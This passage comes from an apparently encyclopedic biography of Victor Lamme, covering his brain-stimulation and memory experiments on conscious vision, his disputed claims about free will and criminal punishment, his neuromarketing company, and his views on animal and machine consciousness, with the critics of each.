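The brain could tell either the frame or the stack from the homogeneous pattern just by detecting edges. But the frame and the stack had the same edges in the same places, so to tell them apart it had to work out whether the middle belonged to the background, much like telling an empty picture frame on a wall from one with a picture in it.

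On three-quarters of the trials, two magnetic pulses 23 milliseconds apart disrupted V1 and V2. Thirteen students took part, each in seven or eight sessions of about 90 minutes, and the analysis included the 11 who could do the task well enough. Accuracy for the two figures depended on when the pulses came:

| Time of the pulses after the pattern appeared | Frame | Stack |
|---|---|---|
| 96–119 milliseconds | Worse | Worse |
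| 156–179 milliseconds | No clear change | No clear change |
| 236–259 milliseconds | No clear change | Worse |

After late pulses, people more often mistook a stack for a frame. They still detected a figure but missed the surface in the middle. Sham stimulation, with the coil tilted away from the head, slowed responses but did not reduce accuracy, so the machine's clicking cannot explain the errors.

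The EEG recordings fit this pattern. Without stimulation, brain responses to stacks and frames differed between 227 and 313 milliseconds. Early pulses eliminated this difference, while pulses in the middle period left it intact. The researchers could not check the effect of late pulses because their electrical interference covered the same part of the recording.

This is good evidence that people need late activity in V1 or V2 to see surfaces, but weaker evidence about where that activity comes from. Stimulation in the middle period did no harm, which suggests that the signal had left these areas and returned, whereas slow horizontal connections should have been active throughout. Wokke and colleagues thought a firm conclusion would require stimulating higher areas as well, and they could not rule out a contribution from attention. They had also chosen the three periods from a pilot study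 of four people, two of whom took part in the main experiment, so the experiment was not an entirely independent test of the timing.

In *Confuse your illusion* (2013), Wokke, Lamme and two colleagues stimulated a higher area, the lateral occipital area, as well as V1/V2. They used a Kanizsa figure, in which discs with a wedge cut out of each make people see a shape that has no drawn outline. Pulses over either site interfered with judging the illusory shape, but the critical moment came later for V1/V2 than for the lateral occipital area. This order supports feedback more directly than the gap in the earlier experiment.

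### Stopping at a signal one cannot see

In Lamme's theory, the feedforward sweep is unconscious even when it reaches the prefrontal cortex. In a series of experiments with Lamme and the psychologist Richard Ridderinkhof, Simon van Gaal tested how far signals from unseen stimuli could travel in the brain.

They chose the ability to stop oneself from acting, which psychologists had long treated as a matter of conscious control. In one task, people press a button as quickly as possible when a ring appears, unless a no-go signal comes just before it. The ring also masks the signal, and *Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes* explains that the experimenter can make the signal visible or invisible by changing the interval between the two. If an invisible no-go signal had no influence, people would respond just as quickly after it as after an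 invisible go signal.

Van Gaal's group also used a version in which the stop signal follows the signal to act. People sometimes held back their response after a stop signal they had not seen, and they were slower when they did respond. *Consciousness and cognitive control*, a review of such work, reports that people who were better at stopping after masked signals had a larger N2, a brain wave that may mark the start of inhibition.

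If the same symbol always meant "stop", a simple habit might explain this. Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues therefore changed the meaning of the symbols from trial to trial in *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* (2011). Unseen no-go signals still produced a larger N2 and P3, a later wave, over the front and centre of the head. In a brain scanning study, van Gaal's group traced the effect of unseen no-go signals to prefrontal areas involved in stopping.

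These results weaken the idea that anything engaging the brain's control areas must be conscious. They do not refute global workspace theory. According to *Maintenance of non-consciously presented information engages the prefrontal cortex*, the theory requires widespread, recurrent activity, and a weak response to a masked signal may fall well short of that. Dehaene himself calls it a "common error" to reduce the workspace to the prefrontal cortex. Van Gaal's findings mainly support Lamme's earlier argument from masking. Lamme still needed evidence that people experience things that never reach the workspace.

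### Fragile visual short-term memory

Lamme looked for that evidence in memory. The American psychologist George Sperling had shown around 1960 that people who glimpse a grid of letters can name only a few of them, but can name nearly any row if a signal indicates which one immediately after the letters vanish. They must briefly have held more than they could report. Psychologists called this store iconic memory. It lasts about half a second, according to *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of the Right Superior Parietal Lobule Modulates the Retro-Cue Benefit*, while working memory lasts longer but typically holds only three or four items.

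Rogier Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) gave the signal much later. People saw eight rectangles, then a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether one had changed orientation. A cue pointing to the rectangle that might have changed helped at any time during the blank interval, but not once the second picture had appeared. Researchers now call a cue given in the interval a retro-cue, because it directs attention back to something that is no longer there.

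The number of items a person remembers can be estimated from the answers. Suppose that someone remembers K of N items and guesses "changed" with probability g when the experimenter tests one of the others. H is the proportion of real changes that the person reports, and F is the proportion of unchanged items that the person wrongly calls changed:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses and gives K = N(H − F). If a person reports 70 per cent of the changes among eight rectangles and gives false alarms on 20 per cent of the trials without a change, K is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 4. If a retro-cue raises the hit rate to 90 per cent and lowers the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, K becomes 6.4. These numbers are invented, but they resemble Landman's results, in which participants remembered about four rectangles without a useful cue and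 most of the eight with one.

Ilja Sligte took up this work as a doctoral student of Lamme and Scholte from 2004 to 2009, according to Academic Tree. In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?* (2008), Sligte, Scholte and Lamme compared cues given just after the first picture vanished, a second after it vanished, and after the second picture appeared. They distinguished iconic memory, which had no measurable limit, from working memory, which had the familiar small capacity. Between these stages they identified a third, which they called fragile visual short-term memory. It lasted about four seconds and held at least twice as much as working memory.

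New images in the same place erase this store, so a cue that arrives with the second picture is too late. A change of brightness alone destroys iconic memory but leaves fragile memory intact, so fragile memory cannot just be an afterimage on the retina. In 2011 Sligte's group reported that magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced working memory but not fragile memory. This fits Lamme's theory, in which loops in visual areas can maintain an image without input from the frontal lobes.

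Many memory researchers doubt that there is a separate store. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* (2021) notes a wide assumption that retro-cues work within working memory, for example by helping people hold on to the cued item or retrieve it before the second picture interferes. The formula for K cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it converts any improvement in accuracy into a larger number of items. However, Landman's group found that a first cue to the wrong rectangle caused no loss if a second cue then pointed to the right one. The uncued items had evidently survived for a while, though perhaps as weak traces in the same store.

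### Were the extra items conscious?

Lamme thinks that people experienced all the rectangles. When we look at a scene, we seem to see much more than the few things we could name afterwards, and the brain does hold much of the rest in the fragile store. On his reading, the cue selects one item for report from an existing experience. The limit of about four items would then apply to access consciousness, while phenomenal consciousness would be much richer.

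But a cue could also retrieve something unconscious and make it conscious for the first time. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett took this view in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011) and argued more generally that no experiment could establish experience without access. They imagined a patient whose colour area works normally but has lost its connections to the rest of the brain. Shown a red apple, the patient says it has no colour and behaves accordingly. A theory like Lamme's implies that the patient may still experience red, even though nothing the patient says or does could confirm it.

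Johannes Fahrenfort, a member of Lamme's group, replied with him in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012). They argued that the science has to explain experience itself, which is a different task from explaining what people can do with information, and that a rule that only reports count settles the dispute by definition. Cohen and Dennett could make the same objection to Lamme, who had proposed defining consciousness as recurrent processing. Cohen and Dennett's patient is also an extreme case. People in the memory experiments can reach any of the items by shifting attention, so at least some indirect tests are possible.

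The Amsterdam group tried two such tests. In *Non-Attended Representations are Perceptual Rather than Unconscious in Nature*, Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) asked whether unattended items are the product of normal perception. People remembered more items when notched discs formed illusory shapes called Kanizsa figures, and the benefit was larger for sensory memory than for working memory. The benefit depended on the illusion, not just the arrangement of the discs. The brain had therefore completed the shapes before attention selected any of them. Vandenbroucke and colleagues concluded that people probably experience unattended items.

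That conclusion assumes that completing an illusory shape requires experience, which is close to what the argument was meant to prove. A critic can accept that the items were perceptual in form but still hold that they were unconscious.

For *Accurate metacognition for visual sensory memory representations* (2014), Annelinde Vandenbroucke's team asked people how confident they were in each answer. Their confidence tracked their accuracy about as well for sensory memory as for working memory, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. One might expect a weaker match if the extra items had been unconscious. But people gave their ratings after the cue and after attending to the item, so the ratings cannot show whether they were conscious of it beforehand.

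Another 2014 paper by the group, *Seeing without knowing*, used no cues. A demanding task kept people's attention away from a Kanizsa figure, and some could not identify it afterwards. Brain scans still showed the activity pattern specific to the illusion, both in these people and in those who had noticed the figure. Researchers have usually taken similar results as evidence of unconscious processing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) offers some support for Lamme's reading, because people who said they had missed an unexpected object still judged its features better than chance. They may have been faintly aware of it. But the paper acknowledges that unconscious information could also produce such judgements, as many researchers believe it does in blindsight.

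Others question the feeling of richness that makes Lamme's interpretation attractive. *Inattentive Perception, Time, and the Incomprehensibility of Consciousness* mentions Susan Blackmore's view that the richness is an illusion, and an account by Brian Odegaard and colleagues in which people overestimate how much they see outside the focus of attention. The memory experiments count against the strongest version of the illusion view, because the details are in the brain and people can use them. Whether people experience the details before using them remains open.

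### Which functions need conscious sight?

Between 2015 and 2020 Lamme tried to make the theory less dependent on that question. If some visual functions occur only when people consciously see, those functions might explain what recurrent processing contributes to experience. Lamme and two colleagues eliminated one candidate in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding* (2015), concluding that the brain can combine features such as colour and shape unconsciously. A joint paper on "no-report paradigms" that year recommended inferring what people see from signs such as eye movements, so that researchers would not mistake brain activity related to answering questions for activity related to seeing. By 2025, when Mudrik, Boly and colleagues published *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Lamme counted even the gist of a scene among the things that the unconscious sweep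 can detect. He tied conscious sight to perceptual organisation (the integration of features into a whole) and perceptual inference (such as seeing a Kanizsa shape). This makes the theory more specific than the claim that loops are conscious, but also easier to challenge. Clear evidence that people can organise a whole scene without any experience of it would count against the theory, and the 2015 result on binding already shows that "integration" needs a narrower definition.

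### Grant, keynote and debate

Lamme received a European Union grant of 2.3 million euros, according to the University of Twente's *A Brain Scan Speaks a Thousand Words*. The University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. V.A.F. (Victor) Lamme* lists his 2010 keynote on unconscious and conscious visual processing at a Nobel Symposium in Stockholm, which was part of the Karolinska Institute's bicentenary.

In 2022 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness invited Lamme to present recurrent processing theory at its "Great Consciousness Debate", alongside Dehaene for the global workspace, Melanie Boly for integrated information theory and Stephen Fleming for higher-order theories, which hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents or monitors it. The organisers asked each speaker what results might change their mind. Mudrik and colleagues report that there was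 more controversy than agreement, even about how to tell whether a state is conscious. In the comparison of theories that the speakers prepared for publication, the potential challenge listed for Lamme's theory is that it departs from introspection and report as the gold standard.

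## Books, business and views on free will, animals and machines, 2008–2026

In his research on vision, Lamme argued that people's reports of their own experience are unreliable. From 2008 he told a wider Dutch public that people's accounts of why they act are just as unreliable. He set out the argument in an essay on criminal law, "Control, free will and other humbug". It appeared in English in *Brain Visions*, a collection on the uses of brain research published by the Dutch technology foresight foundation STT, and in a Dutch justice journal as *Control, vrije wil en andere kletskoek* (2008).

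### A sleepwalker and a toad

The essay opens with Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who fell asleep in front of the television in May 1987. He then drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and nearly killed his father-in-law. Parks remembered none of it. His lawyers argued that he had been sleepwalking and had no conscious control over his actions, and he went free. Lamme asks what conscious control adds for the rest of us if a man can drive a car without being conscious.

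Lamme looks for an answer in how toads hunt. A toad snaps at a cricket because a small moving spot on its retina activates the tectum, a part of the midbrain that drives the right muscles. When a rock is in the way, a second structure, the pretectum, responds to the large object and makes the toad hop sideways, away from its prey. The toad then attacks from a better angle, which makes the automatic sidestep look planned.

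The tectum and pretectum inhibit each other so strongly that only one can stay active, and no third part of the brain chooses between them. When a big cricket is behind a small rock, the tectum stays active and the toad lunges. If the cricket is small and the rock is large, the pretectum stays active instead and the toad hops aside.

Lamme thinks people choose in much the same way, but with a far larger stock of responses. He cites monkeys that had learned to look in the direction that dots were moving. When the dots moved at random, a slight difference in activity between the cells for "left" and "right" grew until one side won. He suggests that undecided voters go through something similar, though he admits that "there are no hard data" for this. He does point to research showing that a candidate's height, face and voice affect elections. This research shows that voters' stated reasons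 don't fully explain their choices, but it doesn't establish how much those reasons contribute.

### From hidden causes to an illusion of control

Lamme relies on Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s to show that conscious decisions come too late. Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a clock hand when they felt the urge. Lamme writes that the brain decided a second or two before the movement and concludes that free will follows the act.

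According to the figures in Kloptdatwel's *Skepsis congres 2011* (2012), a report on a Dutch sceptics' conference, however, brain activity began to build up about 0.5 seconds before the movement, and people reported the urge about 0.2 seconds before it. The urge therefore came after the preparation had begun, which is a problem for the view that a conscious urge starts the process, but it still came before the act.

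Lamme's other main evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. The left hemisphere of such a patient may invent a reason for something the right hemisphere did. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributed this to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, and Lamme thinks that everyone's interpreter is active all day. He traces the interpreter to the ability to predict what others will do from what they want and know. We can predict a toad's next hop quite well by saying that it "wants" a cricket but "knows" the cricket is out of reach, although nothing in the toad's brain works that way. According to Lamme, people came to describe themselves in the same terms and then mistook the description for the cause of their actions. He concludes that "it's an illusion to think that we control our actions with our thoughts".

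Lamme concedes in the essay, however, that the interpreter's reason normally matches the actual cause of the behaviour. If so, the invented reasons of split-brain patients are exceptions, and most people usually know why they acted. The interpreter may still have no influence on behaviour, but a few cases of invented reasons are not enough to show that.

Lamme's view of split-brain patients also changed after his 2006 argument about the silent right hemisphere. In 2017 he, Yair Pinto and Edward de Haan argued that such a patient is a single conscious agent with divided perception. On this view, a patient may still invent reasons, but seems less like two minds, one of which makes excuses for the other.

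### The book and its critics

Lamme expanded the essay into *De vrije wil bestaat niet* (Free will does not exist), published in 2010, which the University of Twente calls a "controversial bestseller". He added well-known studies of obedience and conformity, and odder findings, such as people's tendency to choose the right-most of several socks. He now called the interpreter the *kwebbeldoos*, or chatterbox. In a favourable review on Cogsci.nl, a cognitive science website, the reviewer was persuaded by his case that we have little insight into our motives, but mentioned readers who thought he overstated it, especially when he used Winston Churchill's wartime tactics as evidence.

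The philosopher Herman Philipse was much harsher at the 2011 conference. One of his targets was an experiment in which people taste three glasses of the same cola, each standing in front of a different brand's bottle, and explain why they prefer one. Their reasons must be invented, but Philipse pointed out that this is no evidence about cases in which the drinks do differ. He likewise objected to generalizing from sleepwalkers and other unusual cases to ordinary decisions, and from simple animal brains to human ones.

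Philipse also thought the book refuted itself. If all reasons are rationalisations, Lamme's reasons for this claim are too, and nobody has good grounds to believe him. Lamme could reply that a brain, like a pocket calculator, can reach correct answers without conscious control. But a brain that changes its conclusions when given better evidence is responding to reasons, and many philosophers would call that rational control.

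In *Gedraag je!* (Behave yourself!), a 2011 reply to Lamme, the philosophers Sie and Wouters ask what kind of control he denies. They argue that he may well be right if he means that nobody can make a decision free of the influence of brain and surroundings, but few philosophers think anyone can. He is plainly wrong, in their view, if he means that people cannot adjust their behaviour in response to reasons. Writing an article and moving during an epileptic seizure both have causes in the brain, but only the writing responds to reasons. An editor's request to meet a deadline can make an author work faster, whereas no request will stop the arm movements of a seizure, even if they are hurting the author's own child.

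This is the more damaging objection, because it holds even if nearly all of Lamme's evidence is accepted. On this view, the everyday idea of free will never required an uncaused choice. Lamme has shown that people have less of the ordinary kind of control than they think, but not that they have none.

Another criticism concerns his language. The philosopher Peter Hacker accuses neuroscientists of attributing to part of a person what only the whole person can do, for example when they say that brains make choices. *Strafrecht en neurowetenschappen. Hoop, huiver of hype?*, an article on neuroscience and criminal law, cites Lamme's essay as an example. The wording matters because Lamme's argument contrasts "our brains", which decide, with "we", who make up the reasons. Later in the same essay, he says that a person's real self is spread throughout the brain. If so, a decision by the brain is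 the person's own decision, even if awareness comes late.

Lamme's theory of consciousness only partly fits the idea of a powerless spectator. If consciousness is recurrent processing, it is a physical process that organises what we see and leaves traces in memory, so it must affect what we do. In a 2011 paper, Lamme, Jacob Jolij and others tied perceptual decisions, unlike reflexes, to late visual processing. The theory and the spectator idea are compatible only if the spectator is the verbal commentary and not experience as a whole.

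### Crime and punishment

Lamme denies free will but wants to keep punishment, because people learn from it. He argues that we are what we do, whatever we say about it, so the whole person must answer for what the brain has done. Courts in many countries punish impulsive crimes more lightly than planned ones. In the 2008 essay he recommended the reverse, because an impulsive act reveals a person's most deeply ingrained responses, which take longest to change. He thought talking therapies were useless for some sexual and extremely violent offenders, and suggested strict behavioural therapy, drugs or even brain surgery.

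He compared these ingrained responses to the effects of military drill, but offered no evidence that a longer sentence removes them. Geluk (2016), in *Vrije wil, fictie of non-fictie?*, interviewed him with the neuropsychologist Jelle Jolles and the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, who both think that people have some freedom of choice. By then Lamme thought that prison was usually a very bad place to unlearn crime, because everyone there considers it normal, and he suggested alternatives such as ankle tags. He still asked why the law distinguishes murder from manslaughter, since in his view both come from a brain that does not meet society's expectations.

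In the same interview he discussed a contestant on a Dutch game show who pressed the button by accident, lost the chance of a huge sum and went to court. Lamme thought that the man's whole brain and body had been set on playing safe, and that the act showed who he really was. This theory seems to explain too much, because if every movement reveals the true self, nobody can make a slip, and courts could not distinguish a driver who skids from one who swerves at a pedestrian.

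Roef, in *Heeft het strafrecht wel nodig, wat de neurowetenschap ontkent?*, responds to Lamme and others in defence of criminal law. *Welke vrije wil heeft het strafrecht nodig?* (2013) sets out the main point, which is that courts ask whether the accused had certain capacities, such as the capacity to act for reasons, and not whether a conscious will was the ultimate cause of the act. Brain research could show that a particular defendant lacks these capacities, but a general argument that all behaviour has causes could not.

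### Columns and later books

Lamme wrote a weekly column for the newspaper *nrc.next*, and the University of Amsterdam lists about 40 of them for 2012. That year he also published *Het brein van Beatrix*, on how the news brainwashes its audience, and in 2016 he published *Waarom?* (Why?), on what really drives people. In a magazine interview that year, he said it was fear and greed.

In 2016 and 2017 he wrote several opinion pieces against Dutch euthanasia practice. He argued that it was on a slippery slope, warned of covert advertising for euthanasia and called for a reprimanded doctor to be prosecuted. His objection to "euthanasia marketing" fits his general view that people do not know what is good for them.

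In a column of 16 March 2012, Lamme put too much trust in a brain-scan test for paedophilia. Jorge Ponseti and colleagues had scanned 24 men with paedophilia and 32 other men while they looked at pictures of naked adults and children. The test identified 21 of the 24 and wrongly flagged none of the 32. Lamme concluded that it would never flag an innocent man, and imagined nurseries advertising that their staff had passed.

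Kloptdatwel's *De pedoscan* (2012) explains the mistake. Suppose the test's true specificity, the share of unaffected men it correctly clears, is s. The chance that it clears all 32 is then

s³²

If s is 0.95, this chance is about 19 per cent, so a test that wrongly flags one man in 20 could easily have produced Ponseti's result. Even at 0.91 the chance is about 5 per cent. Lamme assumed that 10 men in 1,000 have paedophilia. A test with a specificity of 91 per cent would find about 9 of them, but it would also flag about 89 of the other 990.

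The researchers had also drawn the line between the groups after collecting the data. They checked it by leaving out one man at a time but did not test it on a new group. All the men with paedophilia had come forward for help, so they may have differed from men who hide it.

### Neurensics

Lamme's argument implies that if people cannot say why they choose, market researchers gain little by asking them. He co-founded the company Neurensics to act on this idea. Neuromarketing World Forum's *Victor Lamme*, a promotional biography, describes it as the first Dutch neuromarketing company to work entirely with functional MRI. Neuromarketing uses measurements of the brain or body to judge how people respond to products and advertisements. In the 2016 interview, Lamme said a growing body of research finds that brain scans show whether people really want to lose weight or stop smoking better than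 their own answers do.

According to Neurensics' *Prof. Dr. Victor Lamme*, Lamme is the company's chief science officer and monitors the validity of its techniques, which means he is judging methods that his own company sells. The company says it has made more than 70,000 MRI scans, worked in ten countries and served over 300 advertisers, but these figures don't show how accurate its predictions are. In a convincing test, outsiders would compare forecasts made before a campaign began with the campaign's actual sales and with the predictions of an ordinary survey.

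The writer Bert Keizer raised a more basic difficulty with Ponseti's test. A scan shows brain activity, but someone must decide which feeling it represents. A man looking at a disturbing picture might feel shame where the researcher expects pleasure. Advertisers face the same problem when they want to know whether a commercial arouses desire or merely attracts attention. A company can partly avoid it by comparing brain patterns directly with sales, without naming the feeling, but the method then depends on the quality of that comparison.

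Lamme told Geluk that modern marketing and propaganda influence behaviour far more effectively than electrical stimulation of the brain, and that people should worry more about manipulation by the media than about new brain technology.

### Panpsychism and animals

The free-will essay says only that the toad does not think, but Lamme's scientific work led him to ask whether it experiences anything when it sees the cricket. His theory ties experience to loops in sensory areas, not to thought or language, so a toad could consciously see without being able to plan. The toad's tectum and pretectum do influence each other, though their mutual inhibition may not be the kind of exchange the theory requires.

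That uncertainty leads towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. Two neurons that excite each other form a loop, and so do a thermostat and the room it heats. If every loop is conscious, experience is almost everywhere. Lamme addressed the problem in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018). Many theories seem to imply that very simple creatures or even lifeless things have experience, so their supporters must either accept this or find a missing ingredient that sets a lower limit. Lamme's work suggests some candidates, such as the changes in synapses he discussed in 2006 and the perceptual organisation he later emphasised. Each would exclude the thermostat but would also make recurrence only part of the explanation.

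In the subtitle of his 2022 paper *Behavioural and Neural Evidence for Conscious Sensation in Animals*, Lamme asks whether the evidence leads inescapably to biopsychism, the view that all living things have some form of sensation. He does not rule out sensation in insects, which have no cerebral cortex. A theory that includes insects cannot require cortical loops, the basis of nearly all his evidence. It would have to specify what an insect's brain and a monkey's visual cortex have in common. Without that, it is hard to draw a sharp line between living things that have sensation and those that don't.

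The abstract of his Oslo lecture that year, in the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters' *What can brain science teach us about consciousness*, ties consciousness more closely to binding and integration than to higher cognition. It refers to a famous experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Lamme promised to explain why missing the gorilla does not mean that people did not see it, and why the gorilla is conscious of them. Both claims depend on giving neural evidence priority over what subjects report, since an animal cannot report its experience. The inference is fairly strong for a gorilla, whose visual system closely resembles ours, and weaker for animals whose brains are less like ours.

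### Machines

The 2018 question about a lower limit also applies to devices, since an engineer can easily build a loop. When Lamme spoke to Geluk about technology in the brain, he was discussing aids such as robotic arms and artificial eyes, not conscious machines. He has made no known public statement on whether current AI systems are conscious.

Others have applied Lamme's theory to machines. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used several theories to compile a list of indicators of consciousness, including two from recurrent processing theory. The parts of a system that handle its input should use recurrence, and they should produce organised, integrated representations of what they perceive. The first indicator requires only that the system's computations repeat the same kind of operation, not that it have physical loops like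 those in a brain. Standard language models produce each piece of text by sending signals forward through their layers, then take that text as input for the next pass. Whether this outer loop counts as recurrence is open to dispute. It is more like someone rereading their own notes than like V1 receiving feedback during a single glance. If consciousness depends on physical loops, as Lamme's theory of the brain suggests, even a program that met both indicators might not be conscious.

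### After the chair

Lamme's chair at the University of Amsterdam ended on 26 January 2026, according to the university's register, which does not mention emeritus status or a farewell lecture. In September 2026, the Neurensics website still described him as a professor at the university and as the company's co-founder and chief science officer.
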